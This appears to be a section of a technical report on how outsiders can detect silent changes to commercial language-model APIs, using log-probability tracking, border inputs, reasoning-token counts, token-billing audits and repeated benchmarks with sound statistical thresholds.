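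Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so they can't run the rank-based test in *DiFR* (2025), which needs a local copy of the model. They can only compare the model's current output with its earlier output.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, as logarithms. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the answer does. If a model replies "Hello", for example, they show how likely the alternatives were.

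Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that needs only one token of output per request:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for a single token, with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates.
2. Repeat this several times in each period. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic.
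3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
5. Run a permutation test on S.

In an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
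|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| "It" | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| "Could" | −2.5 | −2.9 | 0.4 |

Here S is 0.3. With steady values and enough samples, the permutation test would easily detect a shift of that size.

For live monitoring, the researchers used a stricter rule. They queried each endpoint (one model at one provider's address) every hour and compared adjacent windows of 24 responses. They kept a running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 samples. A change counted only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and exceeded 1.0. The running baseline prevents a naturally noisy endpoint from setting off constant alarms.

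The 1.0 threshold is high, because it corresponds to the tokens' probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The published count therefore leaves out small changes, including the shift in the example.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. But open-weight models made up most of the sample.

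| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes. If changes were independent and equally likely everywhere, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so these endpoints seem to have been steadier than most. However, one of the two changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft also serves. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers, so the results don't cover Claude or Gemini.

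No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius told the researchers that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint, so the number of separate events is slightly lower.

### Accuracy and cost against two rivals

The live data can't show how many changes the method missed, so Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared three methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

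| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the lead in accuracy is uncertain. The algebra questions cost more than 2,000 times as much, so the difference in cost is clear.

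Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting some kinds of very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the model's weights deleted. For the same result, the algebra questions needed about 6% deleted and model equality testing needed half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

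### Finding changes with a few tokens of text

The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues presents a test that does not need log-probabilities. The test relies on temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks each token. At temperature zero the system picks the most probable token, so most prompts get the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights.

For a few prompts, the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic then decide which one the model outputs, so the answer varies even at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the answer stops varying. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for prompts with a single leading token but grows without limit for nearly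 all changes when there is a tie.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one border input for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. For monitoring, they used up to five border inputs per endpoint, sampled each 50 times as a reference, and took three new samples of each at every check.

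Fifteen tokens per check, three for each of five prompts, can be enough to detect a changed model. If two tokens are equally likely on each prompt, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a given prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only once in 1,024 checks on average.

In tests on altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

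The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change. The provider Together AI confirmed one of the eight in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

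The choice of prompts affects how easily a test can detect a change. *Can 100 Boring Questions a Day Become an API Thermometer?* (2026) describes a hobby project that began checking GPT-5.6 Sol daily on 22 July 2026. The model answered 7 all 20 times it was asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and Q all 20 times it was asked for a random letter. These 40 questions are far from border inputs, so only a fairly large change would alter the answers. The model was also asked for 20 coin tosses, which gave 15 tails and 5 heads. The tosses are more sensitive to change, but with only 20 of them, a result of 10 tails the next day could easily be chance.

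### What a one-token test misses

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities, including those for many reasoning models. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Access can also become more limited over time. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

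Border inputs avoid this problem but have another, which is that a reasoning model's first token is usually part of its hidden notes. The search for border inputs failed on GPT-OSS through Amazon Bedrock for this reason. Turning reasoning off can solve this on some models, but then the test no longer covers the mode users are complaining about.

A test that checks only the first token of a reply may miss a lowered effort value, because the model can begin exactly as before and stop much sooner. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten outputs by making the token that ends a response more likely, which would leave the first token unchanged. They consider such changes rare, but this is the most important case for someone investigating shorter thinking.

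Many detected changes are harmless. On one endpoint hosted by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that their monitoring system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Nothing in the paper suggests that the changed outputs were worse.

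Changes that reach only some requests are also easy to miss. If a tenth of requests go to a different model, the average log-probabilities move only a tenth as far. S would then exceed 1.0 only if the log-probabilities for the affected responses differed by more than 10 on average, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. A fault such as the 2025 misrouting of Claude requests could stay far below that difference.

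Finally, these requests go straight to the API, so they don't test the harness. All three faults that Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 were in Claude Code, so sending "x" to the API every hour would not have detected them.

### A test that states its own resolution

"No change detected" means little if the test could only have found a huge change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore measures the test's precision before using it. Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Unlike the tests above, this one judges answers, using another AI model as the scorer.

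Kaplan first runs a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, which is the 5% expected by chance.

The noise determines the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time:

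minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest detectable change on self-interest was about 3 points for the open model Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, because that set had only 35 questions. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

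When the test detects no change, Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the range within which a change could have gone undetected. A bound of ±3 points is useful evidence of stability, but one of ±20 points is not.

Kaplan then created drift deliberately by fine-tuning Qwen on medical advice, some of it harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful and reasoning was on, the model's answers about self-interest were only 1.2 points less aligned than after training on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that were 30 points less aligned. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the gap from 21 points to 5.

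If a provider lowers the amount of reasoning, tendencies already in the weights can become visible, and users may think they have a new model. Kaplan found this in one small, deliberately altered model. It may not apply to frontier models, but it is still a good reason to test each effort level that people use.

One of Kaplan's measures, how often the model used up its 8,000-token limit before answering, needs no scorer. The original Qwen almost never ran out. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was too small to be reliable, but either increase was large enough to show that the model had changed.

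### Applying the same logic to reasoning-token counts

The direct test for shorter thinking is still to compare reasoning-token counts on fixed prompts, and OpenAI's API supplies the counts. A workable design might look like this:

1. Choose 20 prompts of varying difficulty that have very short answers.
2. Fix the snapshot, the effort level and every other setting, send the prompts without a harness, and set the output limit high enough that no run gets cut off.
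3. Run each prompt 20 times, spread over several days and times of day. Record the reasoning tokens, the total output tokens and the response time.
4. Repeat the whole procedure later.
5. For each prompt, compare the two sets of counts. Run a permutation test that shuffles the dates only within a prompt, so that hard and easy prompts never mix.

When a provider doesn't report reasoning tokens separately, questions with short answers make them easier to estimate. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses total completion tokens as a stand-in for hidden reasoning, and the two counts are nearly the same when the answer is one word.

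A comparison of averages is enough to detect a general fall. To catch a change that affects only some runs, the tester can borrow the energy distance that Leshin and colleagues use to compare sets of short answers:

energy distance = 2 × average gap between periods − average gap within the first period − average gap within the second

Suppose one prompt used 1,000 and 1,200 reasoning tokens in March, and 500 and 700 in April. The average gap between the months is 500 tokens, and the gap within each month is 200, so the energy distance is 2 × 500 − 200 − 200 = 600. If the two months had the same distribution, it would be close to zero with enough runs.

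The shape of a distribution can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the average. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer's audit of 390,195 Codex responses, in which a suspicious number had exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The spike might hardly have moved the median. It looks like the result of a cut-off somewhere in the system, though OpenAI had given no official cause by 9 July 2026.

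Kaplan's formula gives a rough estimate of the smallest change the test can reliably detect. This example assumes that runs of the same prompt typically differ from the prompt's average by a factor of about 1.65, a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. With 400 runs in each period, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/400), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.1 on the log scale, so the test would usually detect a fall of about 9%. Far fewer runs would be enough to detect the two-thirds fall in Vanik's logs.

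Real conditions would make the test less precise. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model differed by up to 3 points between server instances, and more runs on the same server don't remove this variation. A null test across several ordinary weeks would show how much thinking length drifts when no change has been announced. It would also show how to treat runs with no reasoning, which the tester should count separately because zero has no logarithm.

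This test costs far more than the one-token kind. At an average of 2,000 tokens per run and $15 per million output tokens, each round of 400 runs costs $12, or $624 a year if repeated weekly. With a 5% significance threshold and independent tests, weekly testing also has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence across checks and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. This can delay detection. Their system detected most deliberate changes at the next check but needed 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature.

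Running both kinds of test helps narrow down the cause. If reasoning tokens fall by a third while the first-token probabilities stay the same, the provider is more likely to have changed a limit or the meaning of the effort label than the weights. If both change on the same day, a new model or a change in the serving stack is more likely.

### Auditing the counts that providers report

This kind of test relies on the token count the provider reports. If a model used half as many thinking tokens but the provider reported the old number, the test would miss the change, and customers would pay for tokens the model never generated. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "naive inflation" for the simplest form of this, in which the provider overstates the count without changing the content.

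Researchers have proposed several audits, none of which an ordinary customer can simply run on a closed reasoning model:

| Audit | What it checks | Reported result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Number and relevance of hidden tokens | Detects up to 94.7% of inflated counts | Fingerprints of the hidden reasoning from the provider |
| PALACE | Whether the count is plausible for the prompt and answer | Within 33% of the true count in 63.81% of cases, in one setting | Sample reasoning released by the provider |
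| Sequential audit | Token counts for visible text | Flags a dishonest provider within about 70 outputs | The model's next-token probabilities |

*CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third party to do the audit. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to something a customer could use because, once trained, it estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and answer alone. But its estimates are often off by more than a third, so they can't confirm a modest fall in thinking on any single request. The sequential audit in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) keeps the risk of a false accusation below 5%, but it doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

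Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, conclude that audits based on evidence the provider controls can't guarantee honest counts.

Customers can use response times as a rough check on the reported token count. If the count stays at 4,000 but responses arrive in half the time, either the servers have become faster or the model is writing less. Timing a long visible answer from the same model on the same day would help distinguish the two, since faster servers should speed that up as well.

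## Repeated benchmarks and what they can detect

To tell whether a model's answers have got worse, a tester has to score them at two or more dates, because token counts and changed outputs can't show this. Repeated benchmarks do this by giving the model the same kind of task each time. Small differences in the choice of tasks or the scoring can produce a decline in scores that has little to do with the model's ability, as a well-known study of GPT-4 showed in 2023.

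### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on maths, code, medical exam questions and other tasks. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, though neither could distinguish primes from other numbers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in a reply. They tested the models on composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that the models were mostly guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. In their view, the tests had detected a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

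Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. The June version called nearly all 1,000 numbers composite. (The paper puts the share at 99.7%, but the two parts it adds together, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%.) The results for each half of the test follow from the published figures, if the March version's score on the primes was the same in both editions:

| Numbers in the test | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change |
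|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| 500 composites | about 70% | 99.8% | about +29 points |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |

With only composites in the test, the same two models would have shown a large improvement.

The balanced test also counts against part of the critics' case. The March version scored 84%, well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. It did this by working through the problem, as the prompt asked, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the steps and gave only its final answer, averaging four characters. When the researchers stopped asking for steps, the March version dropped to 59.6% and the June version stayed at about 51%.

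A second maths task shows the effect of the missing steps more clearly. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

| GPT-4 version | Asked to reason step by step | Asked for the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 83.6% | 27.0% |
| June 2023 | 35.2% | 32.0% |

When both versions answered directly, the June version did slightly better, so most of its decline came from no longer writing out its reasoning. Anyone who kept using the old prompt still got worse results. If a differently worded prompt had brought the reasoning back, it would have shown that the model still had the capability.

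### How code formatting produced a collapse

The share of GPT-4's coding answers that were accepted fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and told it to return only code. They submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted it if it was valid Python and passed the tests.

By June, GPT-4 had begun to put three backquotes before and after its code. In a chat window these marks produce a formatted box, but in a Python file they cause a syntax error. The number of accepted programs fell from 26 in March to 5 in June when the output was scored unedited, but rose from 26 (52%) to 35 (70%) when the researchers first removed everything that wasn't code.

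With 50 problems, even the rise to 70% could be chance. The extra marks violated an explicit instruction and broke any software that ran GPT-4's replies directly, but they don't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Chishti and colleagues cite the fall to 10% without the correction and say that it happened "without any version change", but the study they cite compared two separate releases, both available as snapshots through OpenAI's API.

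Formatting also produced a false gain. On a question-answering task that used LangChain, a software framework, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March version often failed to use the format LangChain required. In one case it had found the right answer, but the software couldn't parse the reply and returned an error.

### The BridgeBench retest

The choice of tasks misled people again in April 2026. BridgeMind, which runs a set of AI benchmarks called BridgeBench, announced on X on 12 April that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed". Its accuracy on a test for made-up information had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in about a week, and its rank from second to tenth. The post became one of the main exhibits for people who believed that Anthropic had weakened the model, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*

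The software researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, Claude's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Calcraft attributed most of that drop to a single fabrication in a test that BridgeMind had run only once (quoted in Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*).

If all the figures use the same scale, Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks, so almost the whole decline came from adding harder questions. But the scales may differ, because BridgeMind gives 83.3% for the six tasks in the earlier run and Calcraft gives 87.6%, and the two scores should match. In any case, six tasks are far too few, since the 95% margin of error at a pass rate of 83% is about 30 points.

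Another 2026 study found a change in how a model treats people while the model name stayed the same. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An obvious possible cause is that the alias pointed to a new snapshot by the second test. Kaplan criticises this study and earlier ones of the same kind for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

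Chen and colleagues provided part of such a baseline. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The difference between versions was several times larger than this ordinary variation. Still, two test dates can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual, which is one reason to test every day.

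### MarginLab's daily tracker

MarginLab, an independent group, set up a Claude Code tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. The tracker has run Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the dashboard shows the pass rate by day, week and month, along with tokens, tool calls, cost and running time. It flags a change only if the pass rate moves by more than a threshold, which shrinks as results accumulate.

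In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about four points over a month, according to a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. That fault can't explain much of the drop, because pass rates on those three days would have to be about 40 points below normal to lower a 30-day average by four points.

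On 6 April, the tracker's status was "Nominal", although users were complaining loudly and two of Anthropic's three confirmed faults were still active. The Hacker News user StanAngeloff noted this in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, the thread that spread Stella Laurenzo's GitHub issue. *The Claude Code Nerf* treats this as a sign that benchmarks can look normal while a tool gets worse to use. That may be true, but the scores could also have fallen by less than the tracker can detect.

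### How many tasks a comparison needs

If a model passes 60% of tasks, the standard error of its score on 50 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about ±14 points, so an unchanged model could score 50% one day and 70% the next.

A threshold of 14 points does not mean that the test reliably catches a 14-point fall. If the true fall is exactly 14 points, chance will push the measured fall below the threshold about half the time. To catch a fall 80% of the time, it has to be about 1.4 times as large as the threshold. For MarginLab's published thresholds, this gives:

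| Period | Tasks | Threshold | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | ±13.8 points | about 20 points |
| Week | 350 | ±4.8 points | about 7 points |
| Month | 1,400 | ±2.3 points | about 3 points |

These figures assume the normal pass rate is known exactly. In practice it is also an estimate, so comparing two months of 1,400 tasks each would reliably detect only a fall of about five points.

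The number of tasks needed for a given fall comes from the same multiplier of 2.8 that Kaplan uses for the minimum detectable drift. Squared, it is about 7.85:

tasks per period = 7.85 × variance / fall²

If each period uses a separate sample of tasks, the variance is the sum of the two periods' variances. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the sum is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.4875. Dividing by 0.05² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,500 tasks in each period.

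Rerunning the same tasks in both periods requires far fewer tasks than using different ones. Suppose a fifth of the tasks change outcome between the periods, with 12.5% going from pass to fail and 7.5% from fail to pass. The net fall is again five points, but tasks with unchanged outcomes no longer add noise. The variance drops to 0.2 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 tasks are enough to detect the fall.

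| Fall from 60% | Separate tasks, per period | Same tasks rerun | Days per period at 50 separate tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 380 | about 150 | 8 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 | about 620 | 31 |
| 3 points | about 4,200 | about 1,700 | 85 |

The number of tasks saved depends on how many outcomes change. On medical exam questions, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June 2023, while accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Coding agents' results may vary more from run to run, in which case testing them would require more tasks.

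Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, recommended in the January thread that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five runs would produce 1,500 results a day, about as many as the tracker collected in a month. MarginLab's developer had estimated that 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 through the API, so Press's plan would cost at least $3,000 a day.

Repeated runs are also no substitute for a wide range of tasks. A tester who runs the same 50 tasks 30 times learns a lot about those tasks, but the results may not hold for other work.

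### What "Nominal" could have missed

The confirmed faults in Claude Code would have been hard for the tracker to detect. The caching fault appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and automated benchmarks rarely pause that long. The length limit was in place for four days, enough for the tracker to run about 200 tasks. With that many tasks, the tracker could have reliably detected a fall of about ten points, but Anthropic measured a fall of about 3%.

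The lower effort default lasted at least five weeks and probably affected the tracker, unless MarginLab had set the effort level itself. Anthropic described the loss of intelligence as slight. A drop of one or two points would have been consistent with both that description and a "Nominal" status.

The tracker was also little use for checking the February decline that Laurenzo reported. Opus 4.6 came out at most a few days before it moved to adaptive thinking on 9 February, so the tracker has hardly any earlier Opus 4.6 scores to compare with.

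One commenter on StanAngeloff's thread suspected that Anthropic treats benchmark traffic better than subscribers' requests, particularly if the tester pays by the token. But MarginLab's developer had said in January that its tracker ran on a $200-a-month subscription. Providers might still recognise test questions, as Maier suspects.

A pass rate also leaves out much of what programmers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how often software project maintainers would accept AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written reference fixes. A model could therefore start writing code that breaks a project's conventions and still pass just as many tests.

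### Daily checks and false alarms

A daily test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%, and a year of testing would produce about 18. Half of these would look like declines, and people who already suspect a decline are likely to post a screenshot of one.

False alarms become more common if the tester underestimates the noise. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical AI evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a daily test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one on about one day in three.

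A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. Keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% over a month of daily tests would raise the threshold for 50 tasks from 14 points to about 22. Monthly averages are steadier, but if the tracker updates them every day, two consecutive averages share all but one of their days. A chance dip can stay on the chart for weeks and look like repeated evidence of a decline.

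Change-point tests make better use of a daily series because they accumulate small shortfalls. One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + baseline − today's score − allowance)

Suppose the baseline is 60% and the tester wants to detect a fall of five points. A sensible allowance is half of that, 2.5 points. Each day, the tester adds the model's shortfall from the baseline to a running total and subtracts the allowance. If the model scores 54%, 58% and 52% on the first three days, the total goes from 3.5 to 3 and then to 8.5. When the model is unchanged, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero. After a five-point fall, the total climbs by about 2.5 points a day.

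With 50 tasks a day, an alarm set at a total of about 36 points would give roughly one false alarm a year and would take two weeks on average to detect a five-point fall. The simple daily threshold would catch such a fall on only about one day in nine and would give a false alarm about every 40 days.

This calculation assumes that the baseline is accurate and that one day's noise is unrelated to the next day's. An overloaded server can break the second assumption by lowering scores for several days in a row. The baseline should also stay fixed, because if the tester keeps updating it with recent scores, a slow decline will lower the baseline too and may never trigger the alarm.

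Testers can also search a finished series for the date that best divides it into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring period. Because this picks the best split from many possible dates, they need to compare it with the best splits in randomly shuffled versions of the series. The date is most useful if it matches a changelog entry that the tester hadn't read beforehand.

### A fixed panel of borderline questions

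LiveNerf, an open-source project, gets more information from each question by leaving out those that are too easy or too hard. According to NinjaHawk's *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), the project first put 2,336 science and maths questions to Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. Claude answered about 97% of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. LiveNerf kept 78 that Claude got right only some of the time, and has run them every day since 24 September 2026, with 12 control questions.

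| Period | Accuracy | Change from days 1–10, with standard error | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | – | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk had set in advance. With 780 answers per period, the comparison had a standard error of 1.8 points and would usually detect a fall of about five points. Separate samples of questions would have given a standard error of about 2.5 points, so asking the same questions in each period reduced the variance by about half.

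Anthropic bills thinking as output, so the token counts are direct evidence of thinking length. The median count stayed within about 3% of its starting value. After a month, Opus 5.5 was not thinking noticeably less or doing clearly worse on these questions.

Still, LiveNerf began about two and a half days after the model's launch, so it has no data from that period. Its answers are also short, with a median of about 600 tokens, so they are weak evidence about the hours-long programming sessions that prompted many of the complaints.

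LiveNerf also uses one fixed version of Claude Code as its harness, whereas MarginLab always uses the latest release and Anthropic's top model, according to a statement quoted in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. MarginLab can therefore catch a bad update to Claude Code that LiveNerf would miss. But a drop in MarginLab's scores could come from either the model or the software, while LiveNerf excludes most software changes. Running the same tasks on both the fixed version and the latest release would help separate the effects of the model from those of the software.

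### Controls for a changing test

A test can change even when the tester changes nothing on purpose. A software package may update itself, a website that the tasks rely on may go offline, or the testing computer may slow down, so that more runs hit the time limit. To detect such changes, the tester can save a copy of an open-weight model and run that copy on the same machine every day, with the same tasks, harness and scoring as the commercial model.

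| Commercial model | Frozen model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 5 points | No change | The commercial model, its settings or its serving stack changed |
| Falls 5 points | Falls 5 points | The test became harder or part of it broke |
| No change | Falls 5 points | The test became harder, and an improvement in the commercial model concealed it |

The control model should pass about the same share of the tasks as the commercial model, because if it fails nearly all of them, its score can't fall much further. Subtracting the control's change from the commercial model's adds noise, raising the standard error by a factor of about 1.4 if both series are equally noisy. Running the control daily over a long period reduces this added noise.

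The tester should save the settings and full logs of every run, including the snapshot, the effort level and which model answered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safety classifiers passed a prompt from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. If the classifiers became stricter and sent more prompts to Opus 4.8, the score could fall with no change to Fable 5, and the tester would need to search the logs to find the cause.

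### The 1986 reading anomaly and bridge runs

Educational testers learned how much small changes in a test can matter from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks American pupils' performance. In its 1986 results, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen steeply in only two years. Nothing known about schools could explain such a sudden decline.

The pupils had answered many of the same questions as in 1984, but the organisers had changed the make-up of the test booklets, the order of the questions and the time allowed. In 1988 they gave the old and new versions to comparable random groups of pupils. The groups' scores differed, which showed that the new procedures accounted for much of the apparent fall. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who analysed the anomaly, concluded that anyone who wants to measure change should keep the test and its procedures the same.

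The 1988 experiment was a bridge study. AI testers can do the same when they have to change a harness, task set or scoring rule, by running the old and new setups on the same model in the same week. If the model scores 60% in the old setup and 66% in the new one, then six points of any rise between results from the old setup and results from the new one come from the change in the test.

The adjustment applies only to the model the tester used for the bridge. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain command-line harness, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. Someone who used GPT-5's gap to adjust GPT-5.4's scores would have reported a large decline that never happened. The two-by-two design measures this interaction between model and harness.

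A bridge also has a margin of error. If 500 tasks are run on both setups and a fifth change outcome, the standard error of the adjustment is about two points. That error affects every later comparison with scores from before the break. After four such breaks, the standard error grows to about four points, and a comparison between the two ends of the series could no longer reliably detect a fall of less than 11 points.

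### Leaked, saturated and retired tasks

A fixed set of tasks gradually becomes less useful. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that stale and broken benchmarks do harm because people base decisions on them, and that their makers should keep repairing them. But repairs interrupt a long series of comparable scores. One compromise is to replace a small share of the tasks at a time and run the old and new ones together for a while.

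Leaked tasks can conceal a decline. A new model may have been trained on the answers, and an agent with internet access may find a fix that someone published after the series began. If a new version solves 55% of unfamiliar tasks where the old one solved 60%, but has memorised the answers to a ninth of the set, it will still score 60%. A second set of tasks would show the fall, as long as the tester keeps them private and blocks internet access. Even a private set isn't perfectly safe, because sending tasks to a model's API reveals them to the provider.

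A benchmark becomes insensitive to changes in a model when the model passes nearly everything. Opus 5.5 got about 93% of LiveNerf's original questions right on the first attempt. If a change reduced accuracy by ten points on the 78 borderline questions and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would fall by only about 0.3 points. Detecting that fall would take about 100,000 answers per period, while detecting the ten-point drop using only the borderline questions would take fewer than 400. But a panel chosen for one model may be poorly suited to its successor, because a better model could answer all 78 questions easily.

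Removing tasks from a benchmark can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. If a model passes 30 of 50 tasks and the tester drops five faulty ones that it always failed, its score rises from 60% to 66.7%. The tester can remove this false gain by recalculating every earlier score on the remaining 45 tasks, but only if they kept the result of each task, not just the daily totals.

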